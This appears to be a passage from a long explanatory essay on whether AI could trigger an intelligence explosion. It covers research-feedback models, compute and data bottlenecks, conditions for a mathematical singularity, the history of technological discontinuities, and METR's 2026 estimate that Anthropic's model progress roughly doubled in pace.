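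This is why Ord prefers to call what the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". The number of AI researchers grows, but each is only about as good as a human expert, which isn't quite what Good had in mind. Ord thinks the equation may still be useful as a lower bound, since these researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that worked better. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower $r$. Greater intelligence might help research enormously, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower $r$.

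A better estimate of $r$ would need figures that only the AI companies have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures and a record of how quickly the software improved, outsiders could estimate $r$ for the companies where the loop would run, without counting papers.

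## What could slow or cap the feedback?

The standard equation for the software loop includes the number of researchers but omits most of what they need, such as chips for testing ideas, data for training models, and time for training runs to finish. If any of these stays scarce while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, progress could slow however clever the researchers are.

### Compute for experiments

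Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Suppose an AI company suddenly has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred experiments a week. If thought and experiments are substitutes, the researchers can choose the hundred best experiments, design them well, and learn a lot from each. If they are complements, nearly all the researchers are waiting for chips.

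The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures where a case falls between these extremes. A standard formula combines compute for research, $K$, and research labour, $L$, into total research effort:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is only for illustration. If compute stays fixed and the number of researchers grows, research effort rises by these factors:

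| $\sigma$ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, adding researchers cannot push past a fixed ceiling, as in Amdahl's law. When $\sigma$ is above 1, that ceiling disappears, and whether the loop accelerates depends on $r$, as before.

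*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies spent money. It uses 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are substitutes.

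On this first approach, research compute and labor are substitutes. Each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee, which gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Calculations got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even compared with wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without such experiments. They estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

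So the result depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They might, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Better algorithms wouldn't change this, since they make the experiments and the full-size training run more efficient by the same factor. Better extrapolation from small models to large ones would let researchers keep experiments small. If a test a thousandth of the size of the full run is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests as they could at full size. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at extrapolation as fixed, but AI researchers might keep improving it.

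The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

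Some software improvements, such as the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a study in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. That may be partly because companies were building ever larger models and looked for algorithms to suit them. If they had only a fixed number of chips, they could direct their AI researchers towards improvements that show up in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

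The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop is slower than the software one because it requires building data centres, which local residents may oppose. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data

If AI researchers run short of useful training data, a better algorithm may have little left to learn from. People disagree about how much this matters. Beren Millidge, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, many gains that look like cleverer training came from choosing better text or paying experts to write examples. An earlier study concluded nearly the opposite, that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data.

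Some data improvements, such as removing rubbish from the training text, can happen only once. Practice tasks are more promising, because AI systems can help to write new ones. As with AlphaGo Zero, this works best where a program can mark the answers. Ord points out that existing data contain little of the knowledge that people never put into words, or that depends on the details of a particular situation. Even a very intelligent system could lack skills it has no way to train for.

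A shortage of such data might not slow the loop much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy uses. The loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving much less at running a business or treating patients. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But automated researchers could broaden it by discovering an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would make the shortage of data much less important.

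### Work that AI can't speed up

AI may be very good at some parts of AI research and poor at others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million. AI researchers make one of them a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. Making the first process another hundred times cheaper would save only about half a million dollars more.

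Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress accelerates while AI works through the part it is good at, then slows until AI learns to improve the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

There is some evidence that AI agents run out of easy improvements early. In July 2026 METR published a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. People working on the same problem had needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent gain. The agents made their first gains cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one small model, and a stronger agent might find further gains.

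Judgement about which experiments to run is the part of research that people most often expect to resist automation, but AI's judgement seems to be improving too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, the Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, so this doesn't show that AI can set the direction of a field. But a company can use AI for the many smaller decisions and leave the large ones to its best people.

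### Is the loop strong enough?

All these bottlenecks affect how much a better AI speeds up the work on its successor. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how large this speedup would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so they take $r$ to be 1.
2. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling the effective compute behind a model has added about 4.5 points.
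3. With $r$ at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research productivity. That takes roughly 15 percent more productivity per point.

They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive overall. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

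The true figure could be well below 9 percent because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because speeding up engineers doesn't speed up their experiments. The threshold could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute counts as research effort, effort is growing faster than step 1 assumes, so $r$ is lower.

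Naam, the novelist and technologist, cites the same model in his September 2026 essay and is more pessimistic. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On the scale above, that would mean a gain of only about 1.5 to 3 percent per point. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up the essay as four arguments:

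- AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, according to OpenAI's data.
- AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability should speed it up by less than the one before.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money.
- There was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

Smith, an economics blogger who published the essay, also reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit costs more than the last.

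In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains or make up for a weak loop. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and compute will bring increasing repetition and waste. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show that a swarm can do something remarkable, but they had a precisely stated goal and a program that could check the proof, and an AI company deciding how to train its next model has neither.

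The best reply to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger, and an average over the past hides this. If the fourfold gain over 16 points came entirely from the last eight, each of those points added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Something like this is plausible, because a coding assistant saves almost no time if it needs constant correction but can save a great deal if it rarely does. Cunningham and colleagues also think the returns are rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But if the true gain was only twofold, the same split gives just 9 percent per point.

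METR estimated in November that most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic came from AI, which directly challenges the last of Naam's four arguments. Patel answers the first by comparing AI research to mathematics, since much of the work in both is easy to check. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still matter a great deal. Ord gives the example that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would get a decade of progress every year. Naam himself expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies.

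### Waiting for the next model

Each round of feedback takes time, even when the feedback is strong. If researchers improve the first stage of training, they have to train a new model before they can benefit, which usually takes months. The new model might produce its first improvement within minutes, but training the next model to use it would take months as well.

Better algorithms can shorten the wait for a new model. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and researchers make training 100 times as efficient. They could train the same model in one day, spend another 100 days on a much better one, or split the gain and train a model with ten times the effective compute in ten days. A company can therefore have both shorter runs and better models for as long as it keeps finding large efficiency improvements.

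Other improvements don't need a full training run. Ord notes that redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. But the fast loops tend to run out of improvements. A model that keeps rewriting the software around it will probably make some gains and then stop, because the model itself hasn't changed.

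Ord thinks that most people who model intelligence explosions have neglected the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. Feedback comes in steps, but they usually treat it as continuous. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, each louder sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. We can usually ignore steps that short, but not steps that last for months.

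### When a curve can reach infinity

Let $T_n$ be the time that the $n$th round of the loop takes, and $\Delta A_n$ the ability it adds. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date, a singularity in the mathematical sense, if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

The condition on time requires the rounds to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord names it after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The condition on ability requires the gains to add up without limit.

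If only finitely many rounds of improvement can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, ability is still finite on that date. It is also finite if infinitely many rounds finish but their gains add up to a finite total. If infinitely many rounds finish and their gains grow beyond any finite total, ability passes every finite level before that date.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, as in Moravec's borderline case, so there is no singularity even if ability multiplies by an astronomical factor each time. If the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years instead, the total is finite, and ability reaches infinity even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because those gains have no finite sum. Shortening the rounds therefore matters much more than increasing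 what each one achieves.

If each round of feedback has a minimum length, there can be no singularity in the sense of infinite growth in a finite time. For example, if every round takes at least three months, no more than 40 can finish in ten years, and 40 finite gains can add up to a huge number but not to infinity.

Solomonoff's series of halving intervals does meet the condition on time, but only if the halving never stops. Suppose it reaches a floor of three months, perhaps because nobody can train and test a new model any faster. Each round still doubles ability:

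| Round | Time it takes | Years since the start | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 |
| 5th | 3 months | 4 | 32 |
| 9th | 3 months | 5 | 512 |
| 13th | 3 months | 6 | 8,192 |
| 29th | 3 months | 10 | about 537 million |

With the floor, ability is only 32 at year 4, when it would otherwise have become infinite, and nothing special happens then or later. Ability still grows extremely fast, doubling four times a year, which multiplies it by 16. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, it would not have reached 32 until year 10.

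In this example, growth becomes exponential once the rounds stop getting shorter. It can still be super-exponential with rounds of fixed length if each round multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last. If successive three-month rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it grows about 1,000-fold in the first year and, if the pattern continues, about 67 million-fold in the second. The percentage growth rate keeps rising forever, but ability is finite on every date.

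The equations for the software loop always produce a singularity when $r$ is constant and above 1, because each tiny improvement speeds up the next one instantly. Moravec's equation with $p = 2$ reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time and adds $A^2$ to ability $A$, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. When Ord accounts for the time each round takes, an accelerating loop normally produces super-exponential growth without a singularity.

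Kurzweil had wanted growth of this kind all along. Although he is the person most closely associated with the Singularity, he rejected the mathematical kind, in which growth becomes infinite. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation $dA/dt = kA\log A$. This equation can arise if each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grows.

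### How an explosion might end

If the generation time has a floor and each round improves AI by the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at its usual pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
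4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase is super-exponential. Someone who measured growth during that phase might fit a curve that reaches infinity within a few years, and the curve could match the data very well until the rounds stopped shortening. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether a singularity lies ahead, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the floor was near.

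Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon, for example, would be infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable at the kinds of office and programming tasks in the test. It could still be bad at other things, and another system could be much better at harder tasks. So even if the curve had been right, the infinite horizon that titotal found in one version of the *AI 2027* forecast would not have meant infinite intelligence.

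Ord lists several possible ceilings on real ability:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn some facts, can't predict chaotic systems far ahead, and loses games that are unwinnable.
- **Resources.** Our solar system has one star, and spreading beyond it would take a very long time.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
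- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be much worse than some other design that nobody has found.
- **Training data.** A system can't learn a skill if nothing available to it contains the necessary information.
- **The starting point.** The first system in the loop may have flaws that stop its successors from getting as far as any of the other limits.

People who discuss intelligence explosions often assume that only the first of these would stop one, and imagine a mind that knows everything and never makes a mistake. An explosion could stop far short of that, and two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels. The height of the ceiling has little effect on how long the growth lasts. In the example with the three-month floor, ability would reach a million times its starting level in a little under eight years and a billion times in a little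 over ten, so a ceiling a thousand times higher allows only about two and a half more years of growth.

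## Does AI progress come in jumps, and is it speeding up now?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, scores on tests of AI ability should be rising faster than before. If takeoff begins with a sudden leap, one system should at some point score far above the trend. Other technologies have made such leaps, and their history gives a rough idea of how often to expect one.

### How often technologies jump

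AI Impacts went through nearly 40 technological trends looking for jumps, and measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. AI Impacts called anything over ten years a discontinuity and anything over a hundred a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to extrapolate. By 2020 it had found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities:

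| What jumped | Events |
|---|---|
| Size | Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC; the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858; George Washington Bridge, 1931 |
| Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866; first nonstop flight, 1919; first intercontinental missile, 1958 |
| Altitude reached | The Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon, 1918 |
| Explosive power per kilogram | Nuclear weapons, 1945 |
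| Warmest superconductor | A copper-based ceramic, 1987 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and the average trend had about one per thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people already suspected had jumps.

Seven of the ten events involve either size or crossing the Atlantic, and both kinds have a fairly ordinary explanation. A shipping company can decide to build a ship far bigger than any other without waiting for a scientific discovery. Crossing an ocean is all or nothing, since a telegraph cable that ends ten miles short of Newfoundland carries no messages. AI has rough equivalents of both explanations. A company can decide to train a much larger model, and an AI system that does research but still needs a person for one step of every project may save much less time than one that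 needs nobody.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a sudden jump in technology. They raised explosive power per kilogram by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

### Chess and Go

In chess, too, the same history looks smooth or sudden depending on the measure. A program called Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 and earned a rating of about 1,400, the level of a modest club player. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800, which implies an average gain of a little under 50 points a year. AI Impacts checked the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump as large as ten years of progress, though the most noticeable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

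A program rated $d$ points above its opponent should score, on average per game,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the program gains 50 points a year and the champion's rating stays put, its results against the champion look like this:

| Time | Rating difference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years before parity | −400 | 9% |
| 4 years before | −200 | 24% |
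| Parity | 0 | 50% |
| 4 years after | +200 | 76% |
| 8 years after | +400 | 91% |

The ratings form a straight line when plotted, but a record of only whether a computer could beat the world champion would show decades of failure, then a shift within a few years to nothing but success.

Progress in Go looks sudden even in the ratings. In DeepMind's tests in 2015, the best commercial program rated about 1,930, and AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, about 3,140. But that version of AlphaGo ran on a network of computers with 176 graphics processors. On one machine with eight graphics processors it rated about 2,890, and with just one, about 2,180. The best Go program in the world therefore improved by about 1,200 points at once, but with a single graphics processor AlphaGo was only about 250 points ahead of the best commercial program.

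### What the general tests show

General-purpose AI has no world champion to beat, so researchers combine many tests into an index. The usual method treats each model's ability, $\theta$, and each question's difficulty, $b$, as unknowns, and looks for the values that best explain which models got which questions right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so the Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. If the method spaces the hard questions slightly too far apart, steady progress will look like acceleration.

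Subject to that warning, the index shows a clear speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The original GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and thirteen months later an updated version scored only 127. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by rewarding successful attempts.

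Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked more carefully, using this index and three other measures. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each one predicted the following six months. One was a hyperbola, $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which reaches infinity at the date $t_0$. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as older models. But several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the trend steepened once or is still steepening.

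The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so a change might have been hard to detect. But the three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

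METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, also grew faster. It had been rising about threefold a year before 2024, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year. The post predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reward-based training took up a large share of the compute budget and companies could no longer expand that training so quickly.

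The measure was already becoming imprecise by then. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5 for the model before it. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and the model could do most of them.

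Another problem is that each doubling in task length may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Since recent models are already past 30 minutes, a steady doubling time could hide some real acceleration.

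The horizon can also rise sharply with little change in the system's ability, as Ord noted. Suppose a system completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks get ten times longer. The rate reaches 50 percent at 1,000 hours, so the horizon is about half a working year. If the rate falls by 5 points each time instead, the horizon is a million hours, or 500 years of work. If the rate doesn't fall at all, the horizon is infinite, even though the system still fails one task in five.

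In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite, in an update whose title describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that matter for AI research. Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

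### Was Mythos a jump?

The best candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 in February and Mythos scored roughly 161 two months later. At the earlier pace of about 16 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken six months, so Mythos came about four months ahead of that pace.

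Anthropic's estimates of how much progress sped up depend on when the trend is assumed to have changed. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 4.28 times as fast if it came with Opus 4.6. The second figure comes almost entirely from Mythos, and a single model is weak evidence for a growth rate.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations. The score might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been behind on the index and caught up, or progress might really have sped up. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If so, Mythos would be a bit like the *Great Eastern*, because a company can't repeat such a jump in size every few months.

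Later models made a pure jump less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone still fit a single jump at Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. The unreleased models whose scores METR published in November don't fit, because they keep getting further from the old trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, dprkay (2026) had an AI redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit quite well.

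I think the compromise is the most natural reading of the graph, but either way the jump is small. AI Impacts didn't count anything under ten years as a discontinuity, and the jump with Mythos was four months. Four months matters more in AI than it did in shipbuilding, because AI moves much faster, but it's still only one or two model releases.

### Does AI make the people building it faster?

Faster progress could come from new training methods, more staff or more compute rather than from AI, so several groups have tried to measure directly how much AI helps developers.

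METR's best-known study, from early 2025, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

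The result applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code very well. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, it could no longer measure the effect reliably. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most stay away, a trial underestimates the average gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't time tasks reliably when somebody ran several AI agents at once. It thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

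Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times the code implies. Suppose research needs both code and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them, and code has a weight of one third:

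$$\text{research output} = \text{code}^{1/3} \times \text{other work}^{2/3}$$

Writing eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, then doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa compared several standard models, and all of them gave a gain of more than twofold. But the models assume that each line of code is as useful as a line from before 2025, and at least as concise. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

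Anthropic also tracks the share of work that AI completes, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The rise is very fast, but its direct effect is modest. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did that 26 percent instantly, the whole would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. AI can also help people with the other 74 percent, but the figure doesn't count that help.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

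The most direct evidence comes from METR's visit to Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepted no payment. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down its requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is AECI:

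| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there is hardly any acceleration.

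Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with those companies' models misleading.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a good deal in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments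 that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI wasn't yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of this.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which had good access and was not paid by Anthropic, but needs companies to let it in again.

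Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

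### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that something close to 12 may nevertheless be right, even though models are improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly like this:

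1. Better software and more training compute both make models more capable. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Not all of the doubling comes from AI, so Cotra widens this to between two and three times.
3. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
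4. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

The match between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, since one number comes from assumptions about how research works and the other from emoji votes. But the third step can also be run in reverse. If labour and experiments were such strong complements that extra labour soon achieved nothing, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggested, AI couldn't have sped up research this much. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, compute for experiments has limited research at Anthropic less than some people feared. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

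### One late speed-up, or the start of a loop?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the figures in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on separating the Epoch index by company. The 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If there had been a second speed-up on top of the first, one of these companies should be improving at about four times its original pace, and neither is. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

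Anyone who makes this objection accepts that Anthropic sped up and disputes only the cause. The objection fits METR's view that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's claim that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now, but the material Anthropic removed includes the reasons for that claim.

The cause matters because the two explanations imply different futures. A new training method raises the pace once, and the gains shrink as companies exhaust it. If AI itself is speeding up the research, each better model should raise the pace again, although this feedback could still be too weak to sustain itself. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend heavily on the second explanation.

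So far the evidence points to an acceleration, probably a large one, in at least one company and on tasks with clear answers. This isn't yet an intelligence explosion. Doubling the old pace brings two years of progress in one year, but fitting three years of progress into three months would take a twelvefold speedup. There has also been no discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, since even Mythos was only months ahead of the trend.

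If the pace settles at about double, that would favour nostalgebraist's explanation, while a climb to three or four times would favour METR's. We will need tests that the newest models can still fail to tell the two explanations apart, but Anthropic's models already get most of the questions in its index right.

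## Does a sudden intelligence explosion work as a plot?

Vinge had trouble writing about superhuman minds in fiction long before he forecast them. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The obvious sequel would have followed the first human to get the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. He later recalled that when he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

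### The writer's problem

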